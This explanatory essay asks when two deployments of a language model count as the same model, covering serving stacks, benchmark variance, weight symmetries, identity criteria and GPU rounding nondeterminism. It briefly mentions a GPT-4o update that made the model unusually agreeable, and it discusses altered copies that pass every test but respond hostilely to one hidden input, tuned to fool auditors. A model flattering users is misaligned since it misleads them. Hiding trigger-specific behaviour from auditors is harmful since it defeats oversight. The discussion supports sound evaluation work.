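# When two deployments count as the same AI model

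## From stored weights to an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and computes the probability of each word or word-part that might come next. The network's weights, a long list of numbers, store what it learned in training. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. Some developers keep their weights private and let people use the model only through a website or a programming interface. Others publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run the model. Models with published weights are called open-weight.

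The weights are only a file. To get an answer out of it, somebody has to load it into an inference engine, the software that runs the trained model, and supply chips, software libraries, settings and a format for the conversation. All of this together is the serving stack, and one running installation that people can send questions to is a deployment. A popular open-weight model runs in many deployments at once. People call them all by one name and mostly assume they are one model.

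Two hypothetical deployments, A and B, are advertised under the same model name. Deployment A is the developer's own service. It runs the weights as published, at 16 bits per number, with an engine and chips the developer chose. Deployment B belongs to a hosting company that had no part in the training. The company downloaded the weights, rounded them to 8 bits each to save memory, and serves them with a different engine on another manufacturer's chips. A user sends both deployments the question "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?"

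### One question, two deployments

The widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) traces this question through a model. Before the question reaches the network, the operator's software puts a system prompt in front of it, a standing instruction that the user usually does not see, and adds markers to show where the instruction ends and the user's message begins. A tokenizer then cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and replaces each with an index number. The textbook's system prompt is only two short sentences, but the full text is 29 tokens long, and only eight of them come from the user. Real system prompts can run to thousands of tokens.

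The chat template sets where the markers go. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company that hosts most open-weight models, shows two models that different teams trained further from the same base model, Mistral-7B. The two were trained with different markers and would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones. The template is stored with the tokenizer, outside the weights, so B's operator can replace it or get it wrong. The weights do fix the vector, or list of numbers, that each index number stands for, so a tokenizer with different numbering would feed the network gibberish.

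Small errors at this step can substantially change a model's results. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran the same weights through several engines and found that Ollama added an extra start-of-text token before the prompt, even though they had applied the template themselves and asked for the raw prompt to be left unchanged. Removing that token raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 8.34 percentage points.

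The vectors now pass through the layers of the network. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) gives a short account of how these work. Each block of a transformer has an attention layer, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a second layer that processes each position on its own. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying vectors by matrices, and these matrices are the weights. Even a single prediction takes a lot of arithmetic. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate links to earlier positions (8 attention heads in each of 80 layers, times 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers.

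The weights determine more at this stage than at any other. Together with the architecture (the arrangement of the layers and the formulas inside them), they define one mathematical function that turns a sequence of tokens into a list of scores. The operator chooses which chip computes the function, in what order, and how many digits to keep. These choices wouldn't change the result in exact arithmetic, but real chips round numbers, so the result changes a little. B also starts from matrices that its operator has already rounded. Each engine's programmers write their own code for the architecture or borrow someone else's, and that code can contain mistakes. Pape and colleagues counted 200 engines and hosted services in January 2026.

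The scores that come out are logits, one for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns them into probabilities. If *u* is the logit of a token and τ is a setting called the temperature, the token's probability is exp(*u*/τ) divided by the sum of the same expression over all tokens. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, works this through for the phrase "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words:

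| Next word | Logit | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.9 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| your | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.24 |
| that | −0.5 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.23 |

The software then picks a token, usually by sampling at random according to these probabilities. A lower temperature favours the most likely token, while a higher one makes the probabilities more even. At temperature zero, the software always takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Greedy decoding gives the same text every time if the context and the probabilities are the same, but A and B may not meet that condition. In the toy example, the logits for "all" and "the" are 0.3 apart. Under greedy decoding, B picks the same word as A unless its logits differ from A's by enough to close that gap. The software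 appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again, so once B picks a different word, the two deployments are working on different texts.

The weights have no say over the temperature. The user can set it, and if the user does not, someone else's default applies. The server of vLLM, a popular engine, takes its defaults from a settings file that the model's creator publishes beside the weights, unless the operator switches this off. Other defaults are harder to notice. Ollama applied a repetition penalty, which marks down tokens that have already appeared, even when Pape and colleagues had asked for greedy decoding. Turning the penalty off raised one small reasoning model's GSM8K score by 11.67 points. (A model that works through arithmetic in writing has good reason to repeat its numbers.)

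Generation stops when the software picks a special end-of-response token or when the answer reaches a length limit set by the operator. The weights determine that token's probability, as they do for every other token. Many operators also run a filter, a separate program that can block a question or withhold an answer. The user very probably reads "Charles Darwin" from both deployments, since the differences between A and B would rarely show on an easy question.

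### Measured on one deployment, stated of the model

Differences between two deployments of a model, A and B, are more likely to show in an evaluation. An evaluator gives a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and counts the correct answers, the harmful ones, or whatever else is being measured. A set that many evaluators share is called a benchmark. MMLU, for example, has 15,908 questions from 57 fields. A file of weights cannot answer questions by itself, so the evaluator has to send them to a deployment. If A gets 78 per cent, that score is listed in a table under the model's name, and readers take it to cover B as well, which perhaps nobody tested.

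Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, tested how much this matters using GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. Changing the wording of the prompt and the temperature moved the average score of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, between 74 and 80 per cent, which is within the noise for such a short test. Epoch AI then changed only the company that served the model. Scores differed for every model it tried, and it calls the provider the biggest source of variation in results, especially for open models. Part of the gap came from faults that users of those services would also have met. Some requests kept failing, and Epoch AI counted these as wrong answers. Some providers cut answers off below the length they advertised, and one never received the setting for how long the model should reason, so three levels of effort gave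 the same performance.

The experiment by Pape and colleagues is better controlled, since they ran every engine themselves on one type of chip, with identical weights and greedy decoding. On GSM8K, DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 7B scored 78.47 per cent with Hugging Face's library, the reference, and 61.87 with Ollama. On the same problems, Qwen3 30B stayed within a tenth of a point across all the engines. Attributing a result to "the model" is therefore sometimes harmless and sometimes badly wrong, and readers can seldom tell which. Among 2,257 conference papers whose authors ran open-weight models locally and released no code, only 36 per cent named the engine.

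One could define the developer's own service, A, as the standard. Epoch AI mentions this idea but notes that the developer's service often gives weaker guarantees about data than other hosts do, so evaluators with secret test questions may prefer to avoid it. They then measure a deployment like B and publish the result under the same name.

### One novel, many copies

Philosophers describe this kind of situation with the terms "type" and "token". In 1906 C. S. Peirce pointed out that a printed page has about twenty "the"s on it, although English has only one word "the". He called the word a type and each printed occurrence a token. (These tokens are unrelated to the word-parts above, so "copy" is the safer term here.) The encyclopedia entry *Types and Tokens* (Liebesman 2026) gives the example of *War and Peace*, which has been printed thousands of times. That is true of the novel but not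 of any single volume. On this view, the model is a type, like the novel, and A and B are two copies of it.

Some facts about a type hold for its copies more or less automatically. Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has 405 billion weights whoever runs it. But people learn a benchmark score from a copy and then ascribe it to the type, much as they learn about words from particular sounds and marks. The philosopher Zoltán Szabó asked how a copy of a word must be related to its type for evidence about the copy to justify a belief about the type, and evaluators face the same question about models. Liebesman discusses Szabó's question and suspects that the answer varies from one kind of type to another.

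Copies can also be faulty. A child who spells "color" with a *k* has still written that word, but misspelled it. A butchered performance of "Hey Jude" may still count as a performance of the song because of how the players came to be playing it. By the same reasoning, B could be a bad copy of the model but still a copy. If so, knowing that A and B are the same model would not be enough to show that a score for one applies to the other.

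For a novel, at least, there is usually an agreed text to check the copies against. For a model there are several candidates, and "same model" changes its meaning with each:

- **The same file.** Every stored number is identical. A and B fail this test, because B's operator rounded the weights.
- **The same function.** The philosophers whom Beckmann and Butlin discuss use "model" this way, for the abstract function that an architecture and its weights define. Read strictly, rounded weights define another function. Read more loosely, B is computing A's function with some error.
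- **The same behaviour.** The two give the same answers, or the same answers equally often, or nearly so. How near is near enough is a further choice.
- **The same product.** The two go by one name and customers treat them as interchangeable. A and B pass, at least in their advertising.

Two deployments can be the same model in one of these senses but not in another. They can share a file but behave differently because one has the wrong template, or use different files but behave so alike that no user would notice.

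The difficulty also arises within A. Beckmann and Butlin point out that a provider may handle one turn of a conversation on a server in New York and the next in Texas, while a single chip works on several people's conversations at once. A therefore runs on many machines. If they differ in hardware or settings, "the developer's own service" is a collection of copies, and treating it as one thing assumes an answer to the question about A and B.

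That question combines three: what makes two deployments the same, how anyone could establish that they are, and what an evaluator who has measured A could then conclude about B. The second is difficult because a customer of B sees only the answers, and B's operator may not know or disclose everything about the stack. How we answer one question affects the others. Anyone who holds both files can easily check whether they are the same by comparing checksums, but the template, engine and temperature could still differ. Sameness of behaviour is much closer to what the evaluator needs, but nobody can compare two deployments on every possible prompt.

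## Weights, function or training history: three criteria of identity

Whether two trained networks count as the same model can depend on their stored weights, the functions they compute, or the training that produced them. Practitioners surveyed in *I see models being a whole other thing* (2023) preferred model names that reflect how a model works and what it does over names that reflect its training.

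Glukhov (2026), in *Position: Model identity in machine learning is a convention, not a property*, argues that none of the three can settle the question unaided. The paper is mostly about retraining and updates, but the argument applies just as well to two deployments such as A and B. It runs like this:

1. People who name, version, update or certify a trained system treat it as an object. They therefore need a criterion for when two systems are the same one.
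2. Sameness of function is no use as a criterion, because testing cannot establish it. Two systems can agree on every input in a test set, however large, and differ on an input outside it. One differing answer refutes sameness, but no number of matching answers proves it.
3. Sameness of weights fails for another reason. Many different sets of weights compute one function, so whoever calls one of them "the model" has picked a representative from a crowd.
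4. Sameness of training only moves the problem, since somebody still has to decide when two training runs count as producing the same system.
5. Every claim that two systems are the same model therefore presupposes an equivalence relation, a rule that sorts systems into separate classes. People who make such claims have to choose the relation, and they rarely say which one they chose.

The step about testing rests on the universal approximation theorem, under which a large enough network can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes. So for any set of test inputs, some other network matches a given one on all of them but behaves differently in between. Glukhov contrasts this with ordinary software, which testers can check against a specification, at least in principle exhaustively. The contrast seems overdrawn, since nobody has tested a word processor on every possible document,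 though trained networks do lack a specification to test against.

### One function, 24 files

The step about weights is easy to check by hand in a tiny network with one input, *x*, and one layer of four hidden units, which hold the intermediate values between input and output. Each unit multiplies *x* by its incoming weight and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's value by that unit's outgoing weight and adds up the four products.

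| Hidden unit | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Value at *x* = 2 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Q | 2 | −1 | 4 | −4 |
| R | −1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| S | 3 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

The output at *x* = 2 is 6. The weight file holds eight numbers, first the incoming weights (1, 2, −1, 3) and then the outgoing ones (2, −1, 4, 1). Now swap P and Q. The file becomes (2, 1, −1, 3) and (−1, 2, 4, 1), and the network adds the same four products in a different order. The output is still 6, and it stays unchanged for every other *x* too. (Both weights of a unit have to move together. Someone who swaps only the incoming weights gets 12.)

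Four units can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, so, ignoring rounding, 24 files compute the same function. Ten units would give 3,628,800 files. In a deeper network, each layer can be reordered independently, so two layers of four units give 24 × 24 = 576 files.

Reordering is the simplest of these symmetries. Multiplying P's incoming weight by any positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number also leaves the function unchanged, so there is no limit to the number of equivalent files. Glukhov gives the example of rotating the space in which a network represents its inputs, which changes the stored numbers but preserves the products the network computes from them. The number of units can also change. A layer with only two units, with incoming weights 1 and −1 and outgoing weights 3 and 4, computes exactly the function in the table.

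Engineers usually identify a weight file by its hash, a short code that software computes from every byte of the file. The 24 files have 24 different hashes even though they compute the same function, so a hash is too strict a test of whether two files have the same function. Glukhov proposes what physicists call a gauge fix, which here is a rule for choosing one representative from each group of equivalent files. In the toy network, the rule could be to list the units in increasing order of incoming weight before computing the hash. All 24 files would then have the same hash, but the rescaled versions and the two-unit version would still have different ones. Glukhov's earlier paper, *Permutative redundancy and uncertainty of the objective in deep learning* (2024), discusses such redundancies at more length.

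Two systems can also share a hash and behave differently. Suppose a programmer misreads the file format and treats the first four numbers as the outgoing weights. The same eight numbers, with the same hash, now give 2 at *x* = 2 instead of 6. Pape and colleagues found that real engines can also give different outputs from the same weights. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) explain why hashes work better elsewhere in computing. A hash of a firmware file determines the whole program that an auditor examined. The provider of a hosted AI system assembles the whole configuration at the moment of the request, so there is no single file to hash, and a hash of the weights covers only one component.

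The strictness of the weights criterion is still useful for some jobs. *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (Meiklejohn et al., 2025) argues that publishers of open models should sign them, partly because an attacker could replace a model with malware. Someone who downloads a signed file wants to know that nobody has altered it, so the check should fail even if the weights have only been harmlessly reordered.

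### Four hard cases

The criteria disagree about reordered weights. They also disagree about retraining, where a developer runs the same recipe again with a different random seed, the number that fixes such things as the starting weights and the order of the training examples. A third case is the light fine-tune, which is brief further training on a small set of new examples. A fourth is a copy that someone has altered so that it matches the original on every test but differs on one untested input.

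In the toy network, such an alteration takes only three extra units, provided that each unit also adds a constant before the step that replaces negative results with zero. The extra units all have incoming weight 1. Their constants are −1, −1.5 and −2, and their outgoing weights are 10, −20 and 10. Their contributions sum to zero except between *x* = 1 and *x* = 2. At *x* = 1.5 they add 5, so the copy returns 9.5 where the original returns 4.5. An auditor who tried every whole number from minus a million to a million would find no difference.

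| Case | Weight file | Function | Training history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordered weights | different | same, apart from rounding | same run, then an edit |
| Retraining with another seed | different | different, often with similar scores | same recipe, different run |
| Light fine-tune | different | different, perhaps only slightly | same run, then more training |
| Copy with one hidden difference | different | different, though all tests match | same run, then an edit |

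Comparing the weight files gives the same result in all four cases. A file's hash can't distinguish a harmless reordering of the weights from sabotage, and neither can the training history, since both involve a training run followed by an edit. Only the function the model computes separates the two, and testing can't fully establish that function.

"Same history" can mean the same recipe, the same run or the same descent. *An Ontology for Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a formal vocabulary for networks that predict the forces between atoms, counts models by run. Under its rules, every run produces exactly one trained model, and every trained model has a run that produced it. If a run also saves intermediate checkpoints, the ontology records only the final one. The rules leave open whether two runs could produce the same model, but a second run normally gets a second entry.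 The retrained network is a new model if we count by run, but the same model if we count by recipe.

The training recipe is a loose criterion of identity. Glukhov cites a 2018 study by Morcos, Raghu and Bengio, who found that networks trained on the same task can differ substantially in their internal representations despite comparable performance. Either network will do for someone who needs a classifier with a certain accuracy, but a researcher who has spent months working out what the units of one network respond to has to treat the other as a new object.

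People ordinarily treat a fine-tuned model as the same model because it descends from the original. In April 2025 OpenAI released a training update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, unusually agreeable, and withdrew it within four days. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that the name stayed "GPT-4o" throughout, so researchers who had evaluated the model days earlier couldn't know whether their findings still applied. *Designing Machine Learning Toolboxes* (2021) describes a software design distinction between value objects, such as mathematical objects, and entity objects, which keep a continuous identity while their contents change. In these terms, OpenAI's customers were using an entity object called GPT-4o, while the researchers had evaluated one version of it, which was a value object.

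Accumulated change is also a problem for the descent criterion. If every small fine-tune preserves identity, a long enough series of them turns a model into something quite unlike the original that still counts as the same model. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relative Identity* (2002) discusses the same problem for objects whose parts are replaced one at a time, and suggests comparing each later version with a fixed original instead of its immediate predecessor. A developer could do this with fine-tunes, but would have to choose the original and decide how much a version may differ from it.

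### Is matching behaviour enough?

Glukhov answers three objections. The first, which most engineers would raise, is that two systems that behave alike to within a reasonable tolerance are the same for all practical purposes, so nobody needs to look inside. Glukhov replies that tests can only disprove this kind of sameness. A modified system could pass them all and still respond to one particular input with new and hostile behaviour, a risk that matters in regulated and high-security settings.

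The reply is sound as a warning about adversaries. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a provider who changes a system and tunes the new version to give the old answers to the questions an auditor is likely to ask. More questions of the same kind would not expose that provider. The objection is stronger in ordinary use, where nobody has arranged the untested inputs to cause trouble. If the test questions resemble what users ask, a long run of matching answers is good evidence, though not proof, and people rely on similar evidence when they buy medicines and aircraft parts.

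Glukhov's reply also shifts the subject somewhat, from the objector's point about what makes two systems the same to what anyone can verify. The paper goes too far in calling functional identity "undetermined, not merely difficult to empirically verify". The altered toy network and the original compute different functions because they differ at *x* = 1.5, whether or not anyone tests that input. A language model even has a finite number of possible prompts up to its maximum length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ prompts of ten tokens, which is too many to test exhaustively, but there is still a definite fact about whether two systems would agree on all of them.

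Whether someone can establish that two deployments compute the same function depends on what they can see. An inspector who has both weight files and the code can tell without running any tests that the functions are the same if the files, code and arithmetic are all identical. Identical weights are sufficient for identical function when everything else is fixed, though they aren't necessary. Reordered weights are only slightly harder to check, provided the person who reordered them has disclosed the order, because the inspector can then undo it and compare the files.

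Knowing only the general form of a network can also help. Any network built like the first toy example, with one input and no added constants, computes a straight line on each side of zero, so two tests, at *x* = 1 and *x* = −1, determine its entire function. Sontag proved a much more general result in *For differential equations with r parameters, 2r+1 experiments are enough for identification*. It applies to families of systems that differ only in the values of *r* parameters, and whose outputs depend analytically on the parameters and inputs, meaning that a convergent power series describes the dependence around every point. Almost any random choice of 2*r* + 1 experiments will distinguish every pair of systems in such a family that any experiment could distinguish. A model with 405 billion weights would require about 810 billion tests.

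The theorem doesn't apply to tests of real language models, because it requires exact measurements and inputs that vary continuously, while language models take in discrete tokens and return rounded numbers or plain text. It also fails without the analytic condition. Sontag's counterexamples are smooth systems that respond only to inputs outside the chosen experiments, much like the altered network with its bump between 1 and 2. Still, the theorem shows that finite testing doesn't have to fail in principle. Glukhov assumes a tester who knows nothing about which family of functions the system belongs to, and a customer of a hosted service is often in roughly that position.

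An inspector can also compare two networks without testing them. *On Neural Network Equivalence Checking using SMT Solvers* (2022) describes a method that translates both networks into a logical formula that is true if some input makes their outputs differ. An automatic solver then looks for such an input. If it proves that none exists, the networks are equivalent on every input.

Checking whether two networks compute the same function can take a lot of computation. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) studies networks whose units replace negative values with zero, as the toy network's do. Two such networks compute the same function if the difference between their outputs is zero for every input. This is easy to check for networks with a single hidden layer, because the output can bend only where a unit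 switches on or off. An algorithm can check whether all the bends in the difference cancel and then evaluate it at a few points.

With two or more hidden layers the problem becomes coNP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The proof converts any formula made of true-or-false variables into a network that outputs zero everywhere if no assignment makes the formula true. If some assignment does, the network's output rises above zero only in small boxes around such assignments. A fast method for deciding whether any network is zero everywhere would therefore also quickly decide whether any formula can be made true. So the fourth hard case is hard even for someone who can read every weight.

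*Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that deciding whether two such networks agree even to within a tolerance is also coNP-complete. These are worst-case results, and particular networks can be much easier to compare. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a fast equivalence test for networks that satisfy a condition on their layer widths and whose weights avoid certain special arrangements. Large language models are far bigger than the networks these methods are designed for, and they also use other operations. Glukhov's "cannot establish" is therefore too strong, since an inspector can sometimes establish equivalence easily, and sometimes perhaps not at all in practice.

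### The file, or the process

The second objection is that the weights are the model. Glukhov replies that many sets of weights realize the same function and none of them is privileged, so structure can't ground identity. But someone who identifies the model with its weights can consistently accept all of that and say that the 24 files are 24 models that do the same thing. The redundancy of weights counts against this view only if we already think that systems with the same function should count as one model. A better, practical reason to doubt it is that evaluators care about behaviour. Weights are too fine a criterion for behaviour because they distinguish models that behave the same, and too coarse because they leave out the code that interprets them.

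Some philosophers, too, use the weights to pick out a model without treating the weights as the model itself. *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?* (2026) treats a model, at its most specific level of description, as the probability distribution that one configuration of weights picks out. On that account, all 24 files pick out the same model.

The third objection is that if a company controls and documents its training pipeline, evaluations and audit trail, it matters little which network comes out. Glukhov grants that governing the process this way works well in practice, but replies that the question of identity remains, because the company still needs to know when two runs give the same system and when a deviation makes a replacement instead of an update. The reply succeeds whenever a result from one run has to cover another. If a certified network is retrained, its certificate is worthless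 until somebody decides whether a new seed invalidates it. A company could avoid that decision by evaluating every new network from scratch, at considerable expense. It would still have to decide whether two deployments count as the same model, because the network it evaluated and the one its customers use run on different machines.

### Relative to a purpose

Glukhov's conclusion that people must choose a criterion still holds, but the word "convention" is harder to defend. The philosopher Peter Geach held that any statement that two things are the same is incomplete unless it says they are the same *F*, and that two things can be the same *F* but different *G*s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an airline, which may count one person as two passengers. In Geach's terms, two of the reordered files are the same function but different files.

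According to the encyclopedia, trivial examples give little support to relative identity. Geach called two men with the same surname the same "surman", but this only means that they share a surname. The toy network doesn't require relative identity either. It involves one function and 24 files, each identical to itself in the ordinary sense, and the dispute is over whether "model" refers to the function or to a file.

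Geach's way of talking is still a useful reminder that sameness in one respect guarantees only some shared properties. The encyclopedia illustrates this with arithmetic. Call two whole numbers congruent if they differ by a multiple of 3. Replacing a number in a sum or product with a congruent one gives a congruent result, but 2 and 11 are congruent and only 2 is even. Likewise, all 24 files give the same output at *x* = 2, but the third unit is at zero there in only some of them. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) turns this into a formal test. The function fixes an internal property only if all the networks under consideration that compute that function agree on the property. Among the 24 files, "three units are above zero at *x* = 2" passes, but it fails once the two-unit network is included.

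Even someone who demands sameness in every respect has to choose which respects count. Rodriguez-Pereyra (2025), in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, examines the thesis that no two things are exactly alike. The thesis is trivially true if "being this very thing" counts as a property, so philosophers have to decide which properties count before they have a substantive thesis to discuss. Two byte-for-byte copies of a weight file on servers in New York and Texas differ in location, so anyone who calls them the same model has already decided that location doesn't count.

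The choice of relation depends on the evaluator's purpose, so it isn't a convention in the usual sense. Driving on the left is a convention because driving on the right would work equally well if everyone did it. The gauge fix is also a convention, since decreasing order would serve as well as increasing order. But an evaluator who needs to know whether deployment B gives dangerous answers as often as A can't substitute the file's hash or the training history for behaviour, even if everyone else agrees to. Once the evaluator has chosen a relation, whether A and B stand in it is a matter of fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues similarly against Geach that two things don't become one just because a description is too poor to distinguish them.

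Ristea and Mavroudis's paper is closer to Glukhov's than it sounds when it calls model identity "an empirically verifiable property", a phrase that seems to contradict Glukhov's title. Ristea and Mavroudis also begin with a choice, because they include in a system's configuration whatever may materially affect the behaviour under evaluation, and that depends on the evaluation. They then look for ways to verify that the configuration has stayed the same, while Glukhov is mainly concerned that people make the choice openly. Convention has a role where the purpose doesn't fully settle the question, for instance in whether a fine-tune that changes hardly any answers gets a new version number.

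## Why the same weights give different outputs on different machines

Two deployments that load the same file can give slightly different outputs if their chips or engines add the same products in different orders, because rounding depends on the order of addition. For the same reason, just reordering a network's hidden units can slightly change its output on a real chip.

### Rounding a sum

Language models often run in BF16, a 16-bit numeric format that keeps eight significant binary digits of each number. Eight digits are enough for every whole number up to 256. Between 256 and 512 only the even numbers fit, so 257 has to become something else. It lies exactly halfway between 256 and 258, and the standard rule for ties rounds it to 256. The sum of 256, 1 and 1 therefore depends on where the brackets go:

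- (256 + 1) + 1 = 256, because each 1 in turn disappears in the rounding.
- 256 + (1 + 1) = 258, because the two 1s make 2 before they meet the large number.

Floating-point addition is not associative, so moving the brackets can change the result, because these formats keep a fixed number of significant digits. FP32, which keeps 24 binary digits, gets 258 for both (256 + 1) + 1 and 256 + (1 + 1). But it gets 16,777,216 for (16,777,216 + 1) + 1 and 16,777,218 for 16,777,216 + (1 + 1). More digits make such discrepancies smaller and rarer but don't remove them. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from Thinking Machines, Horace He added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals.

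In a language model, each number that comes out of a matrix multiplication is typically the sum of thousands of products. A GPU, the type of chip that runs most large models, carries out each such operation with a program called a kernel, which often divides a sum among many cores to save time. Suppose a BF16 kernel has to add 256, 1, 1 and 1. A single core working from left to right gets 256. Two cores that take two numbers each get 256 and 2, which add up to 258. A core that starts from the right gets to 3 and then to 259, which rounds to 260. None of these kernels contains a mistake, but rounding makes their results differ from one another and from the exact sum, 259.

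### What changes the order

The chip is the most obvious influence. Engines take many of their kernels from libraries that hold several versions of each operation and select one based on the chip and the shape of the matrices. Some software also times a few candidates on the machine itself and keeps the fastest. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, ran one such search on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. It chose the same settings on all three for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on a single GPU changed the choice for one shape, because timing noise can change which of several nearly equal candidates measures fastest. NVIDIA's tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the matrix multiplication, also cut off low-order digits in ways that vary between generations of chip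 and that the company hasn't documented.

Operators often split a large model across several GPUs. If each GPU computes part of every sum, the parts must then be added together, and four GPUs produce more parts than two. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that token probabilities tended to vary more with four GPUs than with two, particularly in BF16.

Batch size can change the output even when the hardware stays the same. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch so that it can read the weights from memory once for all of them. A large batch has enough work for each core to compute whole sums, but a small one would leave some cores idle, so the software may switch to a kernel that splits each sum between cores. Splitting a sum changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding, so the last digits of one user's result can depend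 on how many other people are using the service.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, ran one prompt through the model Qwen3-8B both alone and in four kinds of batch. The output changed only in a batch of eight, from the 58th token on. Five repeats of the whole experiment didn't reproduce the difference, so the first result shows that batch size can change the output, but not how often it does. Another model, gpt-oss-20b, gave three or four different outputs in each of five repeats. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Verma thinks a rounding difference might change the router's choice, but did not record those choices.

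Prefix caching also changes the order of additions. Many requests begin with the same system prompt, so an engine can save time by storing the attention layers' results for that text and reusing them. Pape and colleagues found that vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp and Ollama all do this by default. Thinking Machines gives the example of a kernel that adds up earlier positions in blocks of 32. If it processes 128 positions together, they fill four blocks. If 80 of them come from the cache and the kernel handles cached and new positions separately, the 80 need three blocks and the remaining 48 need two, so the sum has five pieces instead of four. In Verma's tests, turning the cache on changed the text for 30 to 52 per cent of prompts, depending on the model. It also made one workload with a long shared prompt more than five times faster, so few operators will want to turn it off.

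A CUDA graph is a recorded series of GPU operations that an engine can replay with one command instead of issuing each operation separately. When Pape and colleagues disabled CUDA graphs, some individual answers changed, even in settings where the overall score did not. Replaying the operations should not itself change the results. A likely reason for the differences is that engines record graphs for only certain batch sizes and pad other batches to fit, which changes the shapes that the kernels work on. Running without graphs reduced throughput by 38 per cent in one of Verma's tests.

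The clearest evidence about a single component concerns the kernel for the attention layers. FlashAttention and FlashInfer are two implementations of the same attention formula, and vLLM can use either. Verma ran 256 mathematics problems with greedy decoding and changed nothing but this choice:

| Model | Texts that changed |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, up to 256 tokens | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, up to 512 tokens | 55.1% |
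| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% |

Repeated runs of Qwen3-8B with the same attention kernel differed on less than 1 per cent of prompts, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the change. Verma did not trace which operation differed first, but the two implementations divide the work differently, which is enough to change the rounding.

Kernels also differ in how many digits they keep for a running total. A kernel that keeps the total in FP32 and rounds to BF16 only at the end gets 258 for both versions of the first toy sum, while one that rounds at every step can get 256. Pape and colleagues found that llama.cpp and Ollama accumulate matrix products in FP32, so their results differ slightly from those of engines that stay in FP16 throughout. They also compared engines at every layer boundary and found that no single layer caused the differences, which were small and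 built up from layer to layer.

### How one token redirects the rest

Under greedy decoding, most rounding differences never change the text, but a small one can produce a tie between the top two tokens. Suppose their logits are 12.47 and 12.45 before the final rounding. BF16 numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart, so these round to 12.5 and 12.4375, and greedy decoding picks the first token. On another machine, a different order of addition lowers the first logit by 0.005, to 12.465. This is just below the midpoint of 12.46875, so it also rounds to 12.4375, and the two tokens tie.

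The software now needs a rule for breaking ties. PyTorch, the library many engines are built on, takes the token with the lowest index number, which may well be the second one. Pape and colleagues found that the engine LMDeploy searched for the highest logit with several threads in parallel, so its choice among tied tokens depended on the threads' timing.

Once the two machines choose different words, they are working on different texts, so later differences have nothing to do with rounding and can be as large as those between answers to two different prompts. In one case from the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75 per cent and "have" 43.91 per cent, while another gave "have" 46.65 per cent and "know" 46.64 per cent. A reasoning model that begins a sentence with "I have" instead of "I know" may then try a different method.

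Cooper and colleagues found that the top logit usually leads the second by a wide margin, with a median between 4 and 19 depending on the model, but that the lead is under 0.1 at about one position in a hundred. Moving a BF16 model from one type of GPU to another changed the lead by a median of 0.063. A token flips only if the change reduces the lead and is larger than it, so the lead of 0.3 that "all" had over "the" in the earlier toy example would usually survive the move.

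For small leads, the chance that the lead is below some value *x* is roughly 0.1 × *x*. The chance of a flip at any one token is then about half of 0.1 × 0.063, or 0.003. If *p* is that chance, the chance of at least one flip in a text of *L* tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*:

| Length of text | Chance of at least one flip |
|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 6% |
| 200 tokens | 45% |
| 1,000 tokens | 95% |

Cooper and colleagues did a fuller version of this calculation, using the whole distribution of changes instead of the median. They typically predicted about one and a half times the rate they measured. Depending on the model and the benchmark, between 31 and 100 per cent of problems gave different texts on at least two of the three GPUs. With all arithmetic in FP32, the median change fell to around 0.00002 between two of the GPUs, and fewer than 1 per cent of problems diverged. Reducing the noise tenfold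 only makes flips about ten times rarer, so only exact agreement rules them out completely.

### Twelve configurations

Yuan and colleagues had already tested these effects together. They ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on five sets of mathematics and programming problems. They used 12 configurations, covering every combination of two GPU types (L40S and A100), two GPU counts (two and four) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). They ran each configuration in BF16, FP16 and FP32, always with greedy decoding.

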